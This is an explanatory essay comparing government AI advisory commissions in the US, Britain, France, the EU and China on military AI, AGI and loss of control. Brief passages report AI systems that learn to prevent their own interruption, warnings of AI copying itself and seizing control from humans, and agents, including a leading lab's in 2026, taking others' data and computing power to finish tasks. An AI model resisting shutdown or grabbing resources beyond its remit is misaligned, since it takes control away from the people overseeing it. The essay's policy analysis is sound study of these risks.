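In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Its members spent two years working out how the United States could stay ahead of China. They took accidents with military AI seriously but wrote little about AGI. In November 2024, another commission created by Congress made a crash programme to build AGI its first recommendation.

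### What Congress asked for

Congress told the NSCAI to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security and defence, according to slides by NSCAI (2020). Congress thus assumed that the country should advance AI and mainly wanted to know how. Most of the topics that the commissioners listed in the *Preface* to their final report concerned competitiveness, research investment, the workforce and data. They also listed ethics and the risks of military AI, which included "escalation dynamics" in the statutory wording quoted by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

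The commission's remit was broad enough to include AGI. Congress asked about the future evolution of AI, and its definition of AI covered any "artificial system designed to think or act like a human", according to a footnote in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. But Congress did not include loss of control in its list of topics.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several other commissioners worked for technology companies that stood to gain from federal spending on AI. An early bill in the US Congress would have capped the commission's funding at $10 million.

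The commissioners started work in spring 2019 and decided to publish advice as they went, because AI was changing too fast to wait until the end. They issued an initial report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and several shorter papers. Four of them also testified before the US House of Representatives committee that had drafted the provision creating the commission. After a lawsuit established that open-meeting rules applied to them, they posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and held five public sessions.

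The final report was originally due in October 2020. The commissioners approved it on 1 March 2021, as reported in Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). It ran to 756 pages and included draft bills and executive orders. The commissioners described it as a consensus, although VentureBeat reported that two of them abstained on chapters 2 and 11.

### The argument for speed

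Schmidt and Work wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* contains the main argument, which has five steps:

1. A machine that perceives, decides and acts faster and more accurately than people gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military.
2. Advances in AI build on each other, so whoever moves first gains a lasting lead.
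3. China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade.
4. People cannot fend off cyber attacks, drone swarms or missiles at machine speed without AI of their own.
5. The government must therefore adopt AI faster and spend much more on it.

The fourth step is the strongest, because it concerns particular weapons and a shortage of time that missile defence planners already faced in the 1980s. The second step is weaker. In a January 2021 draft, the NSCAI explained it by comparison with online platforms, where more users produce more data, which improves the algorithms and attracts more users. This may well happen with search engines and shopping sites, but it is less clear why it would happen with weapons, which seldom get much data from real combat.

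The evidence for the third step was also thin in places. The draft cited an article co-written by Schmidt for its claim that China was already an equal in some areas of AI, and a media company's ranking of countries for its ten-year forecast. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was good evidence of ambition but much weaker evidence of ability. The commissioners did acknowledge that American and Chinese researchers depended on each other, and they advised against cutting all ties.

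The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* explains that this meant troops would have basic digital skills and access to the necessary software and infrastructure. The Pentagon would also have to buy technology faster, drop weapons unsuited to the new kind of war and develop new ways of fighting. The commissioners considered the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle and proposed a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants.

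The commission also asked the government to double its spending on AI research outside defence every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. Spending would have risen by $16 billion in the final year alone, and universities would have had to find people and projects for that money within 12 months. The commission called $40 billion to expand AI research a "modest down payment" and expected total federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

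### AGI, loss of control and accidents

According to the contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, two of the 16 chapters are mainly about AI systems going wrong. Chapter 4 deals with autonomous weapons and chapter 7 with reliability. Other chapters cover hostile uses of AI and threats to civil liberties.

The passage on AGI is in an introductory chapter and was one paragraph long in the January draft. The commissioners described AGI as the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise, and noted a debate over whether it would come from specific breakthroughs or from gradual gains in several skills. They expected it to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. They considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but thought the United States "should not shy away" from working towards them. JASON had been less keen in 2017, when it advised the Pentagon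 to keep its spending on AGI modest.

The draft paragraph mentioned no danger from AGI. The published report acknowledged that more general AI might bring new risks, and recommended that the government monitor progress and make sure that AI systems stayed aligned with the country's goals and values. It gave no detailed plan for doing so.

Elsewhere in the introductory chapter, the commissioners gave a reason to doubt their own forecast, as the White House had in 2016. They admitted that forecasting AI was difficult, and wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's.

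The phrase "loss of control" appears once in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the NSCAI report, where it mostly refers to unauthorized people gaining control of a weapon. The commissioners wanted research on locks that would stop such people from using or reprogramming autonomous weapons. They suggested that the United States might share these locks with Russia and China, as it had shared devices to prevent the unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

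| Danger | Where | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from more general AI | Introductory chapter | Monitor progress and keep systems aligned with national goals and values |
| AI authorizes a nuclear launch | Chapter 4 | Declare that only people may do so, and ask Russia and China to do the same |
| Automated systems escalate a conflict by accident | Chapter 4 | Discuss the risk with Russia and China |
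| Badly designed weapons behave unpredictably | Chapter 4 | Agree standards with allies |
| Terrorists or other unauthorized users get autonomous weapons | Chapter 4 | Fund research on technical locks, share intelligence and enforce the law |
| AI fails in conditions its designers did not expect | Chapter 7 | Develop new tests, monitor systems in use and limit the damage from failures |

Chapter 4 takes up 11 pages, not counting its endnotes and title pages. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other groups that study AI risk had urged the commissioners to think "well beyond traditional strategic concerns".

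### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander authorizes their use. It also argued that they might save civilians. According to a study it cited, about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan happened because the forces misidentified the target.

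Once a commander had authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete it without a person approving each step. The need for further approval would depend on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city might need frequent approval, while one under water or in space might need very little. The commissioners feared that requiring approval for each step would lead commanders to use cruder, unguided weapons.

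The commissioners gave three main reasons for rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons. Countries had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the weapons' code, which no military would allow. The commissioners also expected Russia and China not to keep their promises, so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with the view of many human rights and arms control advocates that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the law.

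Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the commission should have looked more closely at the danger to civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target it will strike, and so may not know who will be there. The commission's evidence from Afghanistan does not answer this objection. Better recognition software would reduce one kind of mistake, but the Afghanistan study examined human decisions and could not measure how often an autonomous weapon would make mistakes.

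The commission took a firmer position on nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only people could authorize their use, and to press Russia and China to say the same. AI could still help with early warning. Nobody could verify such pledges either, but the commissioners thought they would be useful, and called the problem a "classic prisoner's dilemma".

The label "prisoner's dilemma" is wrong, though the reasoning behind it is sound. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, so a pledge that nobody can check is useless. The commissioners described a situation in which each country would rather keep people in charge if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, where a pledge can help by building trust. The commissioners conceded in a note that a pledge would not help with a leader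 who trusted machines more than officers to carry out a launch order.

### Justified confidence

Chapter 7 is about when people should rely on an AI system. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the official summary of the chapter, takes the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. By that standard, people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

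The commissioners found those grounds missing. Like the Defense Science Board before them, they found that AI systems were often brittle and that people trusted them either too much or too little. Engineers could not easily predict where a system would start to fail. Agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness, and existing tests could not provide enough assurance. The country would need "an entirely new type" of testing, which the commissioners expected to be hard to develop.

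The commission's proposals resembled JASON's idea of surrounding a neural network with parts that supervise it. Components would check the data they received and passed on, and the wider system would handle errors and limit the damage. The commission also wanted continuous testing, a review process for the riskiest systems, a way for staff to raise concerns and a full-time official responsible for AI in every national security agency. At the time, only the Pentagon had such an official.

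The chapter opens with the warning that if AI proves unreliable, leaders will not adopt it, operators will not use it and Congress will not pay for it. This gave officials who wanted speed a reason to care about safety, specifically about preventing failures that would put users off. It may do little to prevent a rare and very large failure that nobody has seen before.

Chapter 7 is also hard to reconcile with chapter 4, where the commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that American autonomous weapons would be safe and reliable. Those procedures included legal review and approval by senior officials, as the Pentagon's 2012 directive required, but they also relied on testing that the commissioners had found inadequate for AI. Chapter 4 does refer readers to chapter 7 for improvements, so the commissioners may have meant that the procedures could ensure safety and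 reliability once improved.

### Whether racing makes accidents more likely

The commissioners partly accepted an obvious objection to their plan, that competitors in a hurry cut corners. They warned that pressure to keep up could lead countries to field untested systems and to prefer fast-reacting weapons that leave people little time for oversight. Such systems might malfunction, misread signals or interact in untested ways, and a crisis could escalate before diplomats could stop it.

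The commission saw poorly tested autonomous weapons mostly as a danger from other countries. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and a Chinese company was advertising a drone that it said could carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The commission reasoned that if such countries were going to build these weapons anyway, American restraint would leave the world with only the less carefully tested ones. It recommended that the United States compete, test its own systems thoroughly and talk to its rivals about accidents.

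The commissioners proposed that American officials discuss AI in their existing security dialogue with Russia and start an equivalent one with China. The three countries might then agree on rules for encounters between autonomous machines, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. They could also install "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a machine from escalating a conflict in certain situations until a person stepped in. The commissioners cited a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the proposed rules on encounters, and Scharre discussed that report and the commission's at a panel held by the think tank CNAS (2021) that week.

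This was a reasonable answer for weapons whose failures are limited, since an army can test a drone for another six months without losing a war. But it conflicts with the second step of the commission's argument, because the larger the advantage of moving first, the more an army loses with each month of testing and the more tempted it is to skip testing. The 2025 deadline also left only about four years to adopt AI across the armed forces and develop a new kind of testing for it.

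The answer is weaker still for a system that might escape its developers' control, which would be dangerous whoever built it first.

### What became law or policy

Congress adopted some of the commission's recommendations in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, before the final report came out. The commission had sent its advice early, with legal text attached, which probably helped. Later governments also acted on much of what the commission wanted, though many of its proposals had other supporters and might have gone ahead anyway.

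| Recommendation | Later action |
|---|---|
| Spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence by 2026 | A group of senators was still asking for this in 2024 |
| Build a national AI research infrastructure | A small pilot was running on donated equipment in 2024 |
| Rebuild American chip manufacturing | Congress provided about $52 billion for the chip industry in 2022 |
| Control exports of chipmaking equipment | The Commerce Department restricted sales to China in October 2022 |
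| Declare that only people may authorize nuclear weapons | The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a person "in the loop" |
| Ask China for the same commitment | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision |
| Talk to China about AI | The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 |
| Agree standards for military AI with allies | The United States issued a declaration in 2023, which dozens of countries endorsed |

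The nuclear commitment is the clearest success among the safety proposals, though it required very little of the two governments, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Progress on testing was slower. In 2023 the National Academies quoted the commission's call for a new type of testing in a study of the Air Force's testing methods, which were largely ad hoc.

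### The 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project"

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. In its annual report of 19 November 2024, the commission made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

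The commission suggested that the government sign multiyear contracts for the programme with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies, and that the Pentagon give the programme national priority for supplies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had "sort of left" the details "to the executive branch".

It gave little evidence that a race was needed. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quoted its finding that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That finding was about advanced technology in general and did not show that China had a programme to build AGI or was close to succeeding. Kuiken, who also spoke to The Washington Times (2024), mainly argued that the United States had to be the first mover. He told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone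 is headed".

The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent on this point. American scientists raced to build the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and learned late in the war that Germany had never come close. They also had a clear test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded. Without such a test for AGI, officials would struggle to write a contract for it or to tell when they had achieved it.

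Critics noticed that the China commission's recommendations contained nothing about AI safety, alignment or evaluation. In the same list, the commission asked Congress to have auditors investigate safety testing of consumer products and medical devices imported from China. It called for a race to a far more powerful technology without the proposals for testing and talks that the NSCAI had combined with its push for speed.

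Some critics doubted that the money would buy AGI. The New Lines Institute treated the proposal as an example of a common belief among policymakers that larger models and more computing power lead to advanced AI. If that belief is wrong, long contracts for data centres would commit the government to the wrong approach.

Schmidt, the NSCAI's former chairman, also opposed the idea. In March 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke China into sabotage or other hostile action, because rivals would not wait for the United States to gain a permanent advantage over them. That risk was a serious problem for the China commission's plan, which depended on the United States staying ahead long enough to finish the programme.

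The best argument for a government project is more about security than speed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights. A single, well-guarded project could also have more time for testing without domestic competitors. But these arguments favour a project designed for safety, which may have to move more slowly than one designed to win a race.

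Congress does not appear to have created the programme by early December 2026. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* still described AI as unusual among strategic technologies for how little the state was involved in developing it. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme whose stated aim was to speed up scientific discovery with AI. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but AGI development remained with private companies.

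## National inquiries in Britain, France, the European Union and China

Congress had asked its commissions how the United States could keep ahead of China. Governments elsewhere mostly asked broader questions about jobs, rights and public trust, and the British, French and European inquiries did much of their work in public. In 2017 and 2018, parliamentarians in Paris and London nevertheless reached much the same view of superhuman machines as JASON. The British government began writing about the long-term risk of AGI in 2021, and in 2024 a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might try to take control from people.

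### Britain

The British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, examined AI in 2016. He began that February with a seminar at the British Academy, which he chaired with Mark Sedwill, the most senior civil servant at the Home Office. The Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence*, published in November, drew on desk research and a few meetings with scientists, lawyers and companies, including a closed workshop. The paper gave Walport's own views, so it does not show which of the experts agreed with him.

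Walport looked only three to five years ahead, so AGI was mostly outside his scope. He was mainly concerned about privacy, because machine learning could infer things about people from data they had shared for other reasons, and about who would be accountable for an algorithm's decisions. He gave the example of a university that trains a program on its past admissions decisions, so the program learns the prejudices of earlier admissions staff.

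Walport also saw a difficulty in the usual promise to keep a "human in the loop". An official who never questions the machine's advice provides no oversight, but one who overrules it may look reckless, especially if the decision turns out badly. The problem would be worse with a system that was usually better than its supervisor, but he raised it only when discussing advice to civil servants.

Unlike Lighthill's one-man review, the next inquiry described here was the work of a 13-member committee. The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The members included a bishop, a film producer and a sociologist. None was an AI researcher, but Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist, advised them. According to the committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), they received 223 written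 submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. They published the evidence online, visited the AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network. According to Hansard (2018), their chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, later told the House that they had reached a high degree of unanimity over nine months of work.

The committee defined AGI as a machine that could do everything a human mind can, or convincingly imitate it, and found "little to no progress" towards one. It used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise, so most of its conclusions do not apply to AGI. Members wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Their chapter on risk covered legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, and other chapters covered biased data, opaque decisions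 and the power of large technology companies.

The committee based its finding about AGI on a single written submission, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. One well-informed witness may be enough to establish that the field was not advancing in 2017, but his submission is much weaker evidence about the following decades. The summary gives no other argument for setting superintelligence aside. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post from a British think tank, complained about this omission the day after the report came out. Its writer sarcastically asked what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and named Stephen Hawking. The complaint was fair, although Hawking's reputation is not evidence about computers either.

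Public hearings probably encourage this kind of omission. Witnesses can describe losing a job or being refused a loan because of an algorithm, but they have no experience of machines that do not exist yet. Companies also have little reason to reveal unpublished results to a committee that puts its evidence online. The Lords received a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre, but readers cannot know how much it affected their conclusions.

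The committee also recommended that the government convene a global summit on norms for AI. It opposed new AI-specific regulation for the time being, preferring to rely on existing regulators.

Official language changed in September 2021, when ministers wrote in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A "non-aligned" system has goals that conflict with what people want. The strategy was more guarded in an earlier passage, which said that AI's promises had seemed "about 20 years away" since the 1950s and put the effects of existing systems first. But the same passage also described concern about AI safety as "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

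The government offered little evidence for this. Its strategy linked to a 2016 magazine article in which researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell argued that experts really were worried about existential risk from AI. The article supports the claim that serious people held this view, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The government gave neither a probability nor a date.

It is also unclear whether the sentence about AGI came from an adviser, an official or a minister. Ministers thanked the AI Council, a group of advisers from industry, universities and the public sector, which had called for a national strategy in January 2021 and surveyed people working in AI. They did not attribute the sentence to the council or to anyone else. Outsiders can trace Wooldridge's influence on the Lords through a footnote, but they have no such evidence for this later and much more consequential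 sentence.

The policies that followed from the sentence were modest:

- Within six months, the government would set up ways of scanning for future developments in AI safety.
- The Office for AI, a team inside government, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, including whether officials had enough technical expertise.
- Officials would work with defence, the security services and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

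None of these restricted companies, and elsewhere ministers promised the world's most "pro-innovation" regulatory environment. The White House had taken a similar position in 2016, watching for AGI without changing much else, but the British government had now named the risk and made an office responsible for assessing it. It returned to the subject in its 2023 papers on frontier AI.

### France

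France's parliament has an office for assessing science and technology, OPECST, whose members come from both houses. In February 2016 the Senate's economic affairs committee asked it to study AI. The office assigned the study to Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator. De Ganay and Gillot (2017) explained in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* that, with elections approaching, they had only a little over six months for their investigation, so they called it exploratory.

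The two rapporteurs met some of the leading people who worried about advanced AI. In California they visited Google and Facebook and met Stuart Russell, whose textbook on AI they considered unequalled. In Oxford they met Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, who studied existential risk. A day of public hearings in January 2017 drew 97,182 live viewers on Facebook, a record for the Senate.

In *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot thought it made no sense to deny that a machine with general intelligence could exist, and accepted that it might be a risk in the long run. But they called the short-term threat a pure fantasy. In their English summary, they extended this to the medium term, without saying how many years that was.

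Their evidence consisted mostly of the opinions of researchers:

- Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, had written that people who did not know the field's limits came up with many of the disaster scenarios.
- The roboticist Raja Chatila thought machines still lacked any grasp of the meaning of their actions.
- Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, thought nobody could predict when general AI would arrive.
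- Armstrong thought it might come sooner than expected.

The last two opinions do not support the word "fantasy", because nobody can rule out an early date if the date is unpredictable. The rapporteurs could have defended "unlikely" much more easily.

They also relied on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to write convincing replies to Chinese messages. Searle argued that a computer could likewise produce the right answers without understanding them. His argument is relevant to whether a machine can be conscious, but it is little reassurance about danger, because a machine could act effectively and do a great deal of harm without understanding anything.

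The rapporteurs wrote that no serious argument supported the open letter of January 2015, which JASON had also criticized. But in a separate chapter they treated the control of AI systems as a real problem. They wanted research on loss of control and thought people should always be able to switch a robot off. They mentioned Google's work on a "red button" for programs that might otherwise learn to prevent their own interruption.

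They also described a study then under way by Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf. Its scenario was a military crisis caused by AI systems that had no hostile intentions and used only abilities that existed or were in development. Each human choice and automatic step would be harmless by itself, but the combination would be dangerous. Few advisory reports of the period described a loss of control so concretely. This was the rapporteurs' most concrete example of the danger, but they had excluded military AI from their own inquiry because it was largely a matter for international rules and because secrecy would have made information extremely hard to get.

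Their purpose may have influenced their tone as well. They set out to reassure the public by sharing knowledge, and the report's title includes the word "demystified". The first of their 15 proposals was to avoid heavy legal constraints on research, and the last was to watch for alarmist uses of the idea of AI. OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017.

Six months later Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked the mathematician Cédric Villani, a newly elected member of parliament, for a national strategy. Villani's small full-time team included a computer scientist from the research institute Inria, an engineer from the defence procurement agency and four people from the French Digital Council, another advisory body. Villani and his team consulted hundreds of experts, and thousands of members of the public contributed ideas, many through an online platform. Two science fiction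 writers supplied short stories for the report.

In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018), Villani treated the "myth of Singularity", the idea that machines will abruptly outgrow human intelligence, as one of several stories that powerful people in the industry were promoting. He was much more worried about losing control to foreign companies. He thought the countries that led in AI would control the systems everyone else relied on, and that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects. He proposed concentrating on health, ecology, transport and defence, and giving public bodies and smaller companies more access to data. He also wanted researchers to find ways to explain the decisions of opaque algorithms, which could discriminate in areas such as banking and housing.

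Villani had good reason to study who would own the technology, and ownership has become more important since. But whether the owners could control it is a separate question, because a French company could lose control of a system as easily as an American one.

In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, created an Artificial Intelligence Commission to help put France at the forefront of the "AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Its leaders were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. The other members included academics and a trade unionist, as well as Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral; Joëlle Barral of Google; LeCun, whose company was now called Meta; and Cédric O, a former minister who advised Mistral.

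The French Artificial Intelligence Commission gave its 25 proposals to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. Its report, *AI* (2024), called generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, a major turning point. It warned against excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. That balance mostly concerned the economy, as did much of the commission's advice. LeCun brought the panel great technical expertise, but he had been publicly dismissing fears of AI for years, and the 2017 parliamentary inquiry had already relied on him for that view. The panel had no equally prominent member who held the opposite view.

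The French parliament's language changed less than the British government's. The heads of both houses asked OPECST for a new study, which it considered in November 2024. In the study's summary, OPECST still wrote of "irrational anxieties" alongside excessive expectations. At a later public hearing on the subject, the field's advances were described as dizzying, and the fears mentioned included job losses, damage to the environment and the use of creative works to train models.

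### The European Union

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a larger and more varied group, the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its members came from universities, civil society and companies including Google, IBM and SAP. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group, which included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on existential risk. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and issued the final text in April 2019.

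The group started from the fundamental rights in EU law and cited little evidence about what AI systems could do or how often they failed. It concluded that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven voluntary requirements, including human oversight and technical safety.

One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they came out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had been responsible for drafting the "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by governments, and AI systems that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives,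 along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published text referred to "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and called the process "ethics washing", although he thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced.

The two public versions support part of his account, as they show that the group weakened the long-term concerns without removing them. In the December draft, the group gave self-improving AGI and artificial consciousness as examples of such concerns, and admitted that the passage had been highly controversial among members. In the final version, it moved such examples to a footnote and added that many people considered them unrealistic. It still called for regular assessments in the main text, because the possible impact was high and the future uncertain. The texts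 don't show who pressed for each change, because the group negotiated in private.

Another member, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, supported the guidelines in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The digital rights organization Access Now, whose Fanny Hidvégi was also a member, was closer to Metzinger and argued that Europe should now move from ethics to human rights law. The group itself had said that its guidelines were no substitute for regulation. In June 2019 it published a second set of recommendations, which included a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibited social scoring. This counts against the idea that the group served only to keep regulation away. However, the act does not apply to military systems, so it left out another of Metzinger's red lines.

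When 52 people negotiate a text, it tends to lose whatever a determined minority refuses to sign. Readers also cannot tell how strongly the members disagreed. The phrase "critical concerns", for example, could mean that two members wanted a prohibition or that 30 did. Signed appendices, like those Joshua Lederberg had printed for the Defense Science Board in 1984, would have kept that information.

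The AI Act also created a scientific panel with a narrower task. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, on how to test those models and which of them pose "systemic" risks. The act's preamble lists control and alignment problems among the risks to consider. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model. Panel members must be independent of companies that provide AI systems and must declare their interests publicly. In 2025 the Commission set the panel's rules and invited applications for up to 60 places.

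The 2019 group could only publish its concerns, whereas this panel can alert a regulator to a particular model. The panel's independence is limited because the Commission chooses its members and decides how to respond to its alerts. The panel also depends partly on companies and the AI Office for information about models that outsiders cannot examine.

### China

Chinese advisory committees work under closer official supervision. In early 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance. Its chair was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, and its members included Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That June the committee published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance".

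Under the last of these, the committee called for continuing research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that the technology would always develop in ways that benefited society. The British government wrote about non-aligned AGI two years later, but the Chinese wording was vaguer and described no particular danger. The committee also wanted AI to be "secure and controllable". In Chinese policy this phrase can mean that engineers can control a system, but officials have also used it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese also uses the same word for "safety" and "security". A promise of controllable AI may therefore have little to do with what AI researchers call loss of control.

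Later official wording was much more direct. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. Most were familiar, such as biased data, cyber attacks and false information. But at the end of its list of ethical risks, the committee warned that AI might in future acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The committee cited no experiments or studies for this warning and did not estimate when it might happen. It also combined different claims, since a program could copy itself or gather resources without being self-aware.

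The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also guided the work on a revised version, which followed in September 2025. The revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's basic principles. It also put more emphasis on open models, which anyone can download and change, and on the risk that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance rather than law, but companies have good reason to read it closely because the same regulator oversees them and the same committee writes their technical standards.

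Outsiders can compare the two versions, but the texts do not show who proposed the warning about loss of control, who objected or what evidence persuaded the rest. Officially supervised committees also tend to leave out risks that come from the government itself. The 2024 framework covers misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists at some length, but does not examine what a state could do to its own citizens with an AI system that worked as intended.

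The experts' views outside the committees are a little easier to find. Zeng signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk more than a year before the framework appeared, so at least one government adviser in China already took the danger seriously. His signature does not show whether he influenced the official text.

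## Scenario studies and international scientific panels

Most of the bodies described so far heard evidence and reached a single conclusion, usually about what AI would be able to do. Scenario studies and evidence syntheses convey more of the uncertainty. In a scenario study, planners describe several possible futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. An evidence synthesis reports where published research agrees, conflicts or is lacking. Britain used a scenario study in 2023 to prepare for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended the summit commissioned an evidence synthesis, and the United Nations later set up a standing panel to write more of them.

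### The British scenarios

Between April and September 2023, British officials consulted more than 50 experts for the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*. The experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it impossible. The officials observed that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the models.

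They decided that arguing about AGI might not be productive, because a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it. A system could therefore be dangerous even if it is worse than people at many tasks. This undercut one of JASON's reasons for playing down predictions of disaster in 2017, which was that they concerned AGI.

The officials built their scenarios for 2030 around five uncertainties:

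- how capable AI systems become
- who owns them, who can use them, and whether computing power or data runs short
- how well safety measures work
- how widely people use AI, and for what
- how far countries cooperate

The analysts combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for finding which combinations of uncertainties are plausible. If each of the five uncertainties has three possible settings, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, too many to examine one by one. But five uncertainties form only ten pairs, each with nine combinations of settings, so analysts can make 90 comparisons instead. If they decide that two particular settings cannot occur together, they can discard 27 of the 243 combinations. They then choose a few clearly different combinations from those that remain and write a story about each.

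| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Who controls it | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Agents plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves | Open-source developers and anyone who uses their tools | Accidents, cyber attacks and attempts to make bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow systems, including robots, replace many workers | Large technology companies | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
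| AI "Wild West" | Moderately capable systems imitate voices and faces convincingly | Many companies and countries | Fraud and theft on a scale that overwhelms the authorities |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | One system can do almost any mental task | One large company, with rivals close behind | Nobody can be sure that the safety tests work |
| AI disappoints | Systems are only somewhat better than in 2023 | Large laboratories, with smaller firms catching up | Errors, misuse and disappointed investors |

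The officials assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. They deliberately left out favourable futures and any new government action so that policymakers could test their own ideas against difficult conditions. The scenarios are therefore not evidence that bad outcomes are likely.

The first scenario shows how this method can explore outcomes that a single forecast would leave out. Most of the experts did not expect open-source models to catch up with those of the leading laboratories, and a panel that had to agree on one forecast would probably have reported only that view. The scenario describes what would follow if most of the experts were wrong. In it, agents take over other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks, and a leading laboratory's own agents did something similar in 2026.

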